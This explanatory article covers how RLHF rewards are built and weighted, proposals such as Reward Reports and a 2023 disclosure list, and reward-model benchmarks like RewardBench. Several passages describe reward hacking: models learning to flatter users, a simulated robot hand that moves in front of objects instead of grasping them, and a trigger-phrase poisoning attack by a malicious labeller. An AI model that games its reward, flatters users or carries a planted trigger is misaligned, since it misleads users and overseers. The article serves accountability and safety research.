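# Documenting the rewards and benchmark results of language models trained with human feedback

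## How human feedback becomes a reward, and why documentation was proposed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people rate highly. Its best-known products are chatbots. After pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, a language model will often continue a question instead of answering it. RLHF is one of the methods developers use to turn the model into an assistant. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had trained the model with RLHF. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models and listed many ways it can go wrong.

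Training with human feedback is hard to oversee because the finished model's behavior depends heavily on a score, called the reward, which the developer builds and outsiders rarely see. Researchers have therefore proposed that developers document what goes into the reward and publish comparable results for the finished models. What this documentation would need to contain depends on how developers make the reward.

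### From comparisons to a score

The process starts when the developer gives the model a prompt, samples two replies and asks a paid worker which is better. Workers could score each reply instead, but Casper and colleagues report that people calibrate such scores poorly and are less consistent with one another when they use them. However, comparisons don't record how much better the preferred reply was. Suppose one kind of output is always worth 1 to the worker, while another is worth 10 but the worker notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise puts it at 0. The first kind wins most comparisons, even though the second has an average value of 4 by the worker's own faulty estimates.

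Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports how much data OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT inherited. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples to teach the model the question-and-answer format, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that OpenAI did not document whether the reinforcement learning prompts included any from the earlier stages.

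Workers cannot rate every reply that the model writes during training, so the developer fits a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for any prompt and reply. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

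Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two replies, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $P$ is the probability that a worker prefers the first reply. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if the first reply scores 1 point higher, and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the workers' actual choices as probable as possible. To do this, the developer minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the reply the worker chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected.

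Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score leaves the fit unchanged. A reader therefore can't interpret a statement that a model "reached a reward of 3.2" without another score to compare it with.

The score also measures the approval of particular people following particular instructions. In the studies that Casper and colleagues collected, workers agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Standard practice treats the disagreements as noise, which in effect favours the majority's view. People can also approve of replies that don't help the user. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which some workers, ranking replies to messages about self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other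 countries. A reply can also gain approval by sounding confident when it is wrong, or by agreeing with what the user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. Casper and colleagues note that it was still unclear in 2023 how much of the sycophancy in language models comes from RLHF.

### Training against the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. In each round of training, the policy generates replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

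Most developers now add several rewards together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, write out the usual weighted sum. With the penalty term that Lambert gives for RLHF, the whole objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

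The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, which stays fixed.
- $D$ is the set of training prompts, $x$ is one prompt, and $y$ is a reply that the policy writes to it. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average.
- $r_i$ is one reward component, $w_i$ is its weight, and $n$ is the number of components.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over replies have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical.
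- $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. A large $\beta$ holds the policy close to where it began.

The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce text that scores well for bad reasons, which is called reward hacking. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models in training often end up writing nonsense.

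Some real rewards are sums of components. Mu and colleagues, for example, added a weighted set of safety rules to a reward model fitted to human judgements of helpfulness. Each rule rests on yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's values. A second language model, acting as grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward includes these probabilities as features, each with its own weight. It used 20 such features for requests the model should flatly refuse and 18 for requests it should answer. The researchers fitted the weights to rankings of synthetic replies rather than picking them by hand.

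Rewards based on rules in plain English are attractive to document because the rules are much easier to read than the inside of a reward model. But the rules alone would not be enough, because the same rule produces a different reward when a weak grader applies it. When Mu and colleagues checked graders of different sizes against replies that they had labelled themselves, average accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

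"Reward" now covers much more than human feedback. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a fixed check, such as a matching answer or a passed software test, to make the reward harder to hack. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the policy as receiving a reward only when the reply is verifiably correct. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer may still want to reward style, consistency or length, and must still decide how much.

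When no fixed check exists, another language model can grade the reply against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training agents to write research reports, combines a rubric score with rewards for format, citation quality and sufficient use of search tools. It gives the rubric score the largest weight.

A model may have more than one reward to document. Lambert describes recent recipes in which a developer trains several specialist versions of a model, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trains one final model on the specialists' guidance. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten. Documenting the reward for such a model accurately would require an entry for each specialist. Developers of closed models treat grading as something that shapes behaviour. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists its grading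 during reinforcement learning among the things it improved for alignment.

### What the weights decide

An invented example shows what a reader needs to know about a weighted sum of rewards. A user asks a question that rests on a mistake, and the model can give either a blunt, correct reply or a flattering, wrong one. Training combines a main reward for answer quality with a second reward for user approval, using weights that add up to 1.

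| Reply (invented) | Main reward | User approval | Total, all weight on main | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flattering and wrong | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

With all the weight on the main reward, the correct reply scores much higher than the flattering one. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60, and training pushes the policy towards flattery. The two replies tie when the main reward has a weight of 4/7, about 57%. A developer using a higher or lower weight could truthfully publish the same list of components, "answer quality and user approval", so a list without weights does not show what training favours.

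The weights mean little without the range of each component. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues taught a model to call software tools. The reward for correct format was 0 or 1, while the reward for a correct call ranged from −3 to 3. Adding the two with equal weights gives correctness six times the range of format.

The training algorithm also matters. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular one, samples several replies to the same prompt, adds up each reply's rewards, then measures how far each total is above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. With only two replies, the result is always plus or minus 0.71, whatever the gap between their totals. In the invented example, the flattering reply's lead of 0.05 would therefore push the policy as hard as the correct reply's lead of 0.30.

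Liu and colleagues propose standardising each component separately before adding them up. With the same two replies and equal weights, each reply then gets 0.71 on one component and −0.71 on the other. Both total zero, so training on the pair favours neither reply. Two developers could therefore publish identical components and weights when only one of them was training its model to flatter. Real runs use larger groups, where the difference is less stark, but GRPO still failed to distinguish many combinations of rewards that the alternative did distinguish.

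Liu and colleagues also found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often optimizes the easy one regardless of the weights. Their remedy is to make the easy reward conditional. In the example, the developer could count the approval reward only when the main reward reaches 0.6. Under equal weights, the flattering reply would then fall to 0.20, while the correct one would stay at 0.60. This condition changes the result more than most adjustments to the weights would, and it would be easy to leave out of a summary.

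### Why researchers asked for documents

The proposals arose from a complaint by Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023). In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, they observed that finished language models were getting plenty of scrutiny, including from hackers at public events, while developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Outsiders can try to break a chatbot through its public interface, but they can't test a private reward model, which the company may reuse to train its next chatbot.

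Casper and colleagues wanted disclosure for related reasons. It would show how an organisation checks its models, give outsiders a standard to hold it to, and let researchers see whether the known problems of RLHF were shrinking. They also considered the objection that details of training could help others build dangerous systems. They replied that a description of safety measures seldom explains how to build one, and that where it does, the developer can show it privately to auditors. This seems right for some items and doubtful for others. Stating the weight on user approval reveals very little, but sharing a good grader for difficult programming tasks comes closer to showing others how to build such a system.

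Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have long been the normal way to compare models. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records why somebody made a dataset, what it contains and how they collected it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, short documents on what a model is for and how well it performs in different conditions and for different groups of people. Neither format has a separate heading for the reward.

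Present-day versions of this documentation are much longer but still uneven in what they cover. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the chapter on capabilities runs to more than forty pages, while the section on training data and process covers everything after pretraining in one sentence. That sentence gives the aim of training, which is an assistant that behaves in line with the values in Anthropic's published constitution, but it doesn't list any reward components.

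Whether that is a failing depends on the document's purpose. Some documents are meant to inform the public, such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the EU's AI Act requires. It describes the types and quantities of training data. People can use it to debate where the data came from, but not to test a reward.

An auditor can check a claim only if it is specific enough to be wrong. "We reward helpfulness and honesty" is too vague, but an auditor could check "User approval carries a quarter of the weight" by repeating the calculation, given access to the reward models and training settings.

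A document can also trigger a rule, and someone must then decide whether the model it describes meets the rule's conditions. Casper and colleagues mention a ban on deployment until a model meets critical standards, similar to how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates new drugs. Anthropic has voluntarily written a rule of this kind for itself. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, the company must have certain protections in place, including real-time filters and security against theft of the model. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model meets this threshold, but the rule requires a decision, and the company itself decided to treat Opus 5 as meeting it.

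Casper and colleagues called the form the documents should take an area of active work, and noted that the US Federal Trade Commission had put similar questions to OpenAI only after problems with ChatGPT. They wrote that the salient proposals "focus on regular reporting of reward components" and on "the ability to compare the capabilities of language models according to standard benchmarks". For the reporting, which describes what a developer trained a model for, they cited work by Gilbert and colleagues, who designed Reward Reports. For the comparison, which describes the results of that training, they cited HELM, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford.

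## Reward Reports, a running record of what a system optimises

A Reward Report is a document in which a developer records what it has set an AI system to optimise, why it chose that goal, and what happened once people began using the system. The developer updates the report for as long as the system is in use.

The idea first appeared in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper for policymakers. In it, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) considered video recommendations, self-driving cars and power grids, where a system that learns from its own results can change what it manages. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a template with worked examples in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. They revised this second paper in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and its running example is a chatbot. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Sarah Dean,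 Nathan Lambert and Tom Zick wrote both papers, and Aaron Snoswell joined them for the second.

### Why new model cards would not be enough

By 2022 developers could already describe a model in a model card, but Gilbert and colleagues thought that even a new card with every update would leave out too much. One update can undo the protection that an earlier one gave to some group of users, without either card mentioning it. Most people also use a model through an interface that looks the same after the developer replaces the model.

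A dated card for each update would go some way towards solving both problems. It would do less to address their best argument, which is that a model card has no place for the developer's reasoning. The card gives the model's performance, but not why the developer chose this way of training, what it expected to happen, or what evidence would change its mind. Someone who reads two cards can see that a score fell from one version to the next, but can't tell whether the developer expected the fall and accepted it, or never thought about it.

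A model card suits a part that engineers can reuse across products, such as a face detector. A system that learns from its surroundings behaves differently in each place people use it, so Gilbert and colleagues wrote in the white paper that they wanted a separate report for each deployment, begun before release and continued afterwards.

### Three kinds of feedback

The format rests on a classification of feedback, meaning the loops that connect a system with its surroundings.

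In control feedback, a system reacts to what it observes according to a fixed rule. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the room cools. A chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far, but its parameters don't change between messages.

Behaviour feedback changes the rule itself. If the temperature keeps overshooting, a smart thermostat might start turning the furnace on more gently. With a chatbot, the developer collects data on how people used and rated it, then retrains the model. RLHF and the reward both belong to this kind of feedback.

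Exogenous feedback happens in the wider world. If enough homes have smart thermostats, people's idea of a comfortable temperature may shift, and so may a town's electricity demand. Gilbert and colleagues note that chatbots were already affecting web search, content recommendation and several kinds of writing. People who have used chatbots for a year may also rate the same reply differently from people who have never seen one, so a reward model fitted to last year's ratings can go out of date even if nobody changes it.

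A developer can study control feedback before release by talking to the chatbot, and can log its own retraining. Exogenous effects are harder to study because they mostly appear after release and in places where the developer isn't looking. The authors accept that a system could in principle learn to predict such effects and take them into account, but they doubt that any real system would observe enough of the world or plan far enough ahead. They conclude that no developer can write a complete specification in advance, which is their main reason for wanting a document that changes over time.

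The authors argue that a model with fixed parameters can still have changing effects, so the format can suit chatbots even though it was designed for reinforcement learning and most chatbots don't learn while people are using them. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) goes further and recommends treating any AI system as reinforcement learning if it takes in data from its environment to serve an end its designers set. The lack of learning during use matters little for chatbots trained with RLHF anyway, since they have a reward to describe.

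### What goes into a report

The template has 26 entries in six parts.

| Part | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| System details | Who built and runs the system, when this reward is in use, whom to contact, where to read more |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, and why the system should learn it from data; performance metrics; oversight metrics; known failure modes |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, who else has a stake in it, whether it explains its decisions, how people can contest them |
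| Implementation | How the reward works; the environment, measurements, algorithm and data flow; limitations; engineering tricks with a surprisingly large effect |
| Evaluation | How the developer tests the system, the results, how far they hold for real use, and the standards that the system must meet |
| System maintenance | How often the developer will revisit the report, which events will make it do so sooner, and a changelog |

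A few of these entries are especially important for RLHF. Under performance metrics, the developer lists everything in the reward and explains why it chose each metric and where the criteria came from. It also lists metrics that it used to tune the system but left out of the reward. This second list is easy to overlook but important for language models. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a chatbot and releases the one that test users like best. The users' approval then determines which version the public gets, even though it was never part of the reward.

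Oversight metrics are measures that the developer tracks but deliberately keeps out of the reward. The developer has to explain why it tracks them and why it keeps them out. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues insisted that good documentation needs rich measurements of behaviour beyond the reward, to guard against reward hacking. For example, a developer that rewards user approval could track how often users approve of wrong replies, and never train on that figure.

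In the entry on known failure modes, the developer describes earlier cases of reward hacking in the same field and says how the new system avoids them. In a 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew, OpenAI added user approval to the reward. A developer that did the same would have to explain in this entry why the model won't learn to flatter users.

In the entry on reward details, the developer says whether it scaled several terms to make a single one, and how it chose the weights. The wording would let a developer reply that it adjusted the weights until human raters preferred the results, without giving any numbers. The entry also doesn't mention the range of each component. Liu and colleagues recommend standardising each component separately, which would probably belong under engineering tricks, where the template gives normalisation as an example.

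The authors' own report on Project Flow, a research testbed for traffic control, shows how good an answer can be. They imagine a system that advises self-driving cars near a Californian freeway exit, in order to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. At each moment $t$ its reward is:

$$r(t) = \lVert v_{\mathrm{des}} \rVert - \lVert v_{\mathrm{des}} - v(t) \rVert - \alpha \sum_i \max\left[h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0\right]$$

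Here $v_{\mathrm{des}}$ is the desired speed of the traffic, 25 metres per second, $v(t)$ is its actual speed, and $h_i(t)$ is the gap in seconds between self-driving car $i$ and the vehicle ahead. The smallest gap without a penalty, $h_{\max}$, is 1 second, and the weight $\alpha$ is 0.1. The constant first term makes the reward positive at nearly every step, so a collision, which ends the simulation, deprives the system of all the reward it could have received afterwards.

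A reader can use these numbers to work out how the system trades speed against following distance. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and ten of the cars follow half a second behind the car in front, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.5 = 19.5. A car driving bumper to bumper lowers the reward by at most 0.1, so ten such cars lower it only as much as traffic moving 1 metre per second too slowly. The penalty for tailgating is therefore mild, and most of the protection against crashes has to come from the first term.

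The weights in a language model's reward are harder to interpret because the components are often the outputs of other models. To help with this, the white paper describes removing one component at a time and recording how the trained system's behaviour changes. It recommends that developers document the procedure as well as the result, since several rewards may pass such a test while reflecting different ideas of what the system is for.

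### Triggers and the changelog

An update trigger is an event that makes the developer reopen the report ahead of schedule. Gilbert and colleagues suggest two kinds: a metric crossing a safety threshold, or an audit demanded by a group of affected people who have the power to do so. Triggers are useful because they are set early. If a developer has promised to reopen the report when users' approval of wrong answers rises by two percentage points, it will find a three-point rise harder to dismiss in the week of a launch.

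The changelog records each update to the system or the report, what prompted it, and what the developer learned. The authors call it "the key difference" from other kinds of documentation. Lambert says in *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, part of a Hugging Face online course, that the changelog should include both changes in data or training settings from the designers and harmful or unexpected behaviour that users have noticed.

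The report for the imaginary traffic system is now at version 0.6. In version 0.3, the designers found that the average reward on the real road was lower than the simulation had predicted, which prompted a technical review. The simulated stretch of road, at 500 metres, turned out to be too short for stop-and-go waves to form. After consulting Caltrans, the state's transport department, the designers extended it to 800 metres. A model card for the finished system might well have given the 800-metre length, but a regulator reading it would not have learned that the first version failed or how the designers noticed.

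### BlenderBot 3

The traffic example had the advantage of simple physical quantities, and its deployment was invented. The authors also wrote a report on a real chatbot, BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022. Conditions were about as good as outsiders could hope for, because Meta had published a research paper, a model card, a logbook and the underlying 175-billion-parameter language model, and its BlenderBot team helped with the report. Meta did not market the chatbot as a reinforcement learning system, but the authors thought the template still applied because users could vote each message up or down and Meta intended to use this feedback in later training.

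The report describes how feedback reached Meta. A user who voted a message down could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude". A classifier then tried to separate sincere users from hostile ones, and only conversations it classified as sincere went into the training data. Understanding what BlenderBot would learn requires knowing about this classifier, because its mistakes affect whose feedback is used.

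The evaluation part is better still, since it raises doubts about Meta's results instead of simply copying them. About 46% of paid crowdworkers rated BlenderBot 3 as knowledgeable, against 23% for the previous version, but their conversations were only 15 messages long and might not resemble longer conversations with the public. Users voted up only about 4% of messages from the largest model and flagged around 1% as off topic, so the public's votes may have captured only the very best and worst replies. When asked why a reply from a smaller version was bad, crowdworkers tended to find it off topic, while ordinary users were more likely to call it rude. A reward model fitted to one group's complaints would therefore have learned something different from one fitted to the other's.

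The entries on the reward are much weaker. The authors list user votes and several safety classifiers under performance metrics, then write under reward details that the reward is based on minimising safety risk. They don't explain how the votes fit into this, and they give no weights. The entries on how Meta measured the components of the reward and on engineering tricks are blank.

Much of the rest concerns decisions that Meta had not announced. Meta had said that it would retrain the model, but not how often or on which data. The authors wondered how it would weigh feedback from the public against the labels it had paid for, and how it would update the filter for hostile users once they learned to get around it. They could only guess that an update might be triggered by a public scandal like the one over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had tricked into repeating offensive messages.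 As of January 2023, Meta had not specified any such trigger, and BlenderBot 3 had received no updates. The changelog entry therefore mostly gives advice on keeping a changelog, then describes a different Meta model.

The blanks may mean that Meta had no schedule for retraining, or that it had one and didn't share it. Some answers plainly come from outside the company. One includes the phrase "to my knowledge", and according to another there "doesn't seem to be" a single contact for feedback. The exercise still had some value, because a Reward Report makes missing update triggers visible. A model card has no line for them, so a company without any can publish a complete card.

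### Who has used the format

The March 2023 paper and its appendix contain four reports, covering BlenderBot 3, Project Flow, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, and the film recommender MovieLens. The researchers who proposed Reward Reports were responsible for all four, and Soham Mehta contributed to the one on BlenderBot. Meta's help with that report is the only sign that a large developer took part.

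The Reward Reports project had hoped for more example reports. Its *Building Accountable and Transparent RL* announces a June 2022 workshop where participants would try out the template, and lists "a rich set" of example reports among the intended results. The project also opened a public GitHub repository with a template and a guide for contributors.

The Reward Reports website links to that repository but names no organisation that has adopted the format. Nobody seems to have maintained the site for several years. It still advertises for interns, and its team page lists five academics and describes Lambert as a researcher at Hugging Face who is about to spend the summer of 2021 at DeepMind. He has since led post-training for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI and now runs a non-profit called Trillium Labs, according to *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier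 model experience*, the page that introduces his newsletter, Interconnects.

No developer of a leading model appears there. These companies have kept to their own formats, such as Anthropic's system cards. Some developers of open models, including DeepSeek, have published reward formulas in technical papers, but without the triggers or the changelog.

### Would it work?

Poor uptake of Reward Reports is weak evidence about their quality, because companies had a strong reason not to write them, one that the white paper presents as a benefit. Under negligence law, a firm is liable for harm only if it could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. Gilbert and colleagues argued that AI developers can often escape blame because nobody can show what they foresaw. They describe Reward Reports, which would show this, as "design receipts" that people could use in court. This is a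 good argument for requiring companies to write the reports, but it also explains why a company's lawyers would advise against writing one voluntarily.

Competition is another reason. In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert guessed that companies offered no outside access to their reward models because they either thought nobody would use it or feared that rivals would use it to reproduce their products. In Hugging Face's course, he responds to corporate secrecy by arguing that the burden of documentation falls on the public, who can write the reports themselves. The BlenderBot example shows that outsiders can describe the interface, question the evaluations and point out missing policies, but can't supply the weights in a private reward. BlenderBot was also an unusually open system whose developers answered questions.

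A report written by the developer would still be only the developer's own account. The template includes an entry on how to verify that the system meets its standards, but it gives auditors no right to see the reward models or training logs. The authors reply that a report has to exist before anyone can audit it. They wanted third parties to audit the reports and public authorities eventually to certify systems for use in particular fields, and their intended readers included the US Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Transportation. This is a reasonable but partial answer. The changelog would also provide a modest check without an auditor, if outsiders keep the old versions. For example, a developer that predicted in March that a new reward would not increase flattery couldn't easily claim in June that it had expected the increase.

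The work involved is a weaker objection. Writing twenty-six entries for each deployment and revising them repeatedly would be a burden for a small firm or a university group. The white paper allows for this by letting the frequency of reviews depend on the field and its risks, and by concentrating on safety-critical uses. For a company that already publishes long system cards, the writing can't be the main difficulty.

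A more serious problem is that the answers are hard to compare. Under the same heading, one report gives a formula with every constant and another gives a sentence about safety risk. In response to a question about which outside agency's role the system takes over, the BlenderBot report names Meta AI, which answers a different question. Gilbert and colleagues chose open questions because they thought yes-or-no answers would hide too much. They are probably right about the reasons behind a design, but the template could have required numbers for weights, ranges and retraining dates without losing any of the discussion. The white paper predicts that standardised reports will eventually become part of certification, which would presumably make the answers more uniform.

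The hardest problem is the number of training environments and how often they change, which could hardly have been foreseen in 2022. The Reward Reports template has one entry for the reward and one for the environment, meaning the setting in which the system acts and receives its reward. That suits a freeway exit, but a language model may now train in thousands of environments, each a set of tasks with its own grader, and developers keep changing the mixture. The headline remark in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* is that training recipes have changed more in the last year than in the previous three. A one-sentence summary of 2,000 environments would be useless, but half a page on each would fill a thousand pages.

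The template has no entry for how training is divided among environments, though it does ask whether the developer reweights its data. A workable version for current models would probably group environments by type of grader, such as software tests, answer checks, rubrics and reward models fitted to human judgements, and state each group's share of training. It could then describe individually only the environments where the developer had caught the model cheating or where a grader had changed, and leave the full list for auditors. The changelog would need little alteration and might be more useful than before, because with so many graders, a reader trying to explain a change in the model's behaviour most needs to know which graders changed shortly before it.

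## The 2023 disclosure list for RLHF and the testing of reward models

A Reward Report documents one system throughout its life. Casper and colleagues, whose 2023 survey pointed to the format, also listed eleven items that a company should disclose about a model trained with human feedback if people will use it for high-stakes or safety-critical work. They included each item because it could expose a particular kind of failure.

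| Heading | What the company discloses | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | The pretraining process and its data | The model picked up biases before any human feedback |
| | How it selected and trained the workers | Workers are malicious, unrepresentative or not up to the task |
| | How it chose the examples they judged | Examples don't resemble real use, include too few attacks, or contain data that someone has poisoned |
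| | The type of feedback, such as comparisons or scores | There is too little feedback, or each judgement carries too little information |
| | Quality control, and how consistent workers were with each other | Judgements are careless |
| Reward model | The loss function, and how it treats disagreement | The formula misrepresents what people want |
| | Tests of the reward model, including attempts to fool it | Bad replies get high scores |
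| Policy | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to break it and checks for risky abilities such as deceiving people | The model learned bad behaviour |
| Systemic safety measures | Internal and external audits | The company knows of risks that the public doesn't |
| | Expected risks and failure modes | Nobody can hold the company to what it foresaw |
| | Plans for monitoring and correcting failures | Problems continue after release |

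### What the items would reveal

How a company picks the workers who give feedback can help explain how its models behave. OpenAI has said it chose people partly because they agreed with its researchers' judgements, so its early reward models probably reflected the researchers' views more closely than if it had picked workers at random. About half of those workers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. At Anthropic, 68% of the workers were white. Other researchers had found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. Casper and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but they could identify a likely one from the details the companies had published about their workers.

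The item on examples covers deliberate attacks as well as poor sampling. Anthropic had let workers hold open-ended conversations with its models. A malicious worker could have used that freedom to prefer a harmful reply whenever a certain phrase appeared, which might teach the model to misbehave in response to that phrase. Nobody knew in 2023 how practical this attack would be against RLHF, though a similar attack on another kind of fine-tuning had needed very few examples.

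A figure for consistency between workers is useful but easy to misread, because workers who all miss the same error agree perfectly. In one experiment, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. In another, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images and couldn't tell whether it was grasping an object or was merely in front of it, so the hand learned to move in front of the object. The list has no item for what the workers could see or how long they had, and it probably needs one.

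The item on disagreement is more technical, and a short calculation shows why it matters. Suppose 60% of workers prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. The Bradley-Terry formula fits this by giving A a score $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, above B's. So far nothing is lost, since a small gap in scores correctly records a mild preference. But the policy then trains against those scores. For a single reward with the usual penalty, theory gives the best possible policy:

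$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, the ideal policy is $1.5^{1/\beta}$ times as likely to write A as B. When $\beta$ is 1, the factor is 1.5 and the policy reproduces the workers' 60–40 split. When $\beta$ is 0.05, a realistic value, the factor is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, and the policy almost never writes the reply the minority preferred. Real training runs stop short of the ideal policy but move the model toward it.

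A reader who knew the loss function but not $\beta$ could not tell these two cases apart. The list doesn't ask for $\beta$, the weights on different reward components, or the training algorithm, though these settings determine how hard a model trains against its reward. Its only item on the policy is a report of test results, which is needed because a model can behave badly even when its reward is right, for instance when users' requests differ from the training prompts. Five of the list's eleven items concern human feedback and the data behind it, which reflects when the list was written. For a model trained largely against software tests and other automatic graders, those items cover only part of what shaped it.

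### Public or private disclosure

Casper and colleagues suggest that companies show sensitive details only to auditors, which suits some items better than others. Publishing how a company recruited workers, or that it used the Bradley-Terry formula, would not help anyone build a stronger model. Pretraining data is more sensitive because a good recipe for it has commercial value, although EU law now requires a public summary. Results from testing the reward model seem well suited to auditor-only disclosure, since the tests might find text that fools the model, which attackers could try on the finished product.

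Casper and colleagues wanted transparency mainly so that researchers could track the known problems of RLHF, and private disclosure does little to help with that. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can hold one company to account, but can't add much to what the field knows. The proposal asks for transparency "with the public and/or auditors", which leaves the choice to the company, and a company has obvious reasons to choose auditors. The proposal would have been stronger if it had specified in advance which items should go only to auditors and which should be public, as most of them could be.

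### Whose preferences, and why one number?

In their 2023 history of RLHF, Lambert and colleagues asked whether a reward model can represent human preferences at all. If it cannot, a company could disclose everything on the list and still be building the wrong kind of model.

They traced the idea of weighing outcomes by value and probability back through Jeremy Bentham, who thought everything in life could be weighed, to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662. Reinforcement learning took its mathematics from control engineering, where a goal such as finishing a task with the least energy has a definite best answer. RLHF applies much the same mathematics to preferences, which may not have one. It also assumes that all preferences can be measured, an assumption most of its users never discuss.

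There are reasons to doubt this. People's choices depend on how a screen displays the options. Their preferences change over the years, and perhaps over an afternoon of labelling. Some economists add that people have preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to want less sugar, which a choice between two replies doesn't record.

Combining different people's preferences makes it harder. Suppose one worker ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three replies the same score, as it would if the workers had no preferences, even though each has a firm ranking. Economists have known since 1950 that no voting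 method satisfies every reasonable standard of fairness. One way to avoid the problem is to compare how strongly different people feel, but the usual comparisons in RLHF don't record strength.

A company can still use a score. Elections also compress many views into one result, and people accept them partly because they know who voted and how the votes were counted. Lambert and colleagues wanted answers to similar questions, such as whether paid workers follow their instructions or their own values, how many people it takes to represent a population, and whether a judgement about healthcare advice counts the same as one about food. They also pointed out that developers presume a reward model's preferences come only from the feedback data. A reward model starts as a language model, however, so it might already have some preferences before it is trained on that data.

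They called for test questions in different categories, comparisons of scores for harmful and neutral text, and searches for strings with strangely high or low scores. Other researchers and two of the three authors have since done most of this on open reward models.

### RewardBench

Researchers had usually checked a reward model by holding back some of the workers' judgements and seeing how many it predicted. Because workers disagree with each other, accuracy on these tests reaches at most 60% to 70%, and nobody can tell whether a mismatch is the model's mistake or the worker's. The alternative was to train a whole policy on the reward model and evaluate that. This is expensive, and if people then rate the policy's replies, the same human blind spots affect both the training and the test.

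*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by using pairs of replies in which one is better for a reason that someone can verify. For example, one reply might contain working code and the other the same code with a bug. The reward model scores each reply separately and gets the item right if the better one scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. The benchmark has 2,985 items: 358 on ordinary chat, 456 on harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on mathematics and code. The overall score also includes older sets of human judgements, at half weight.

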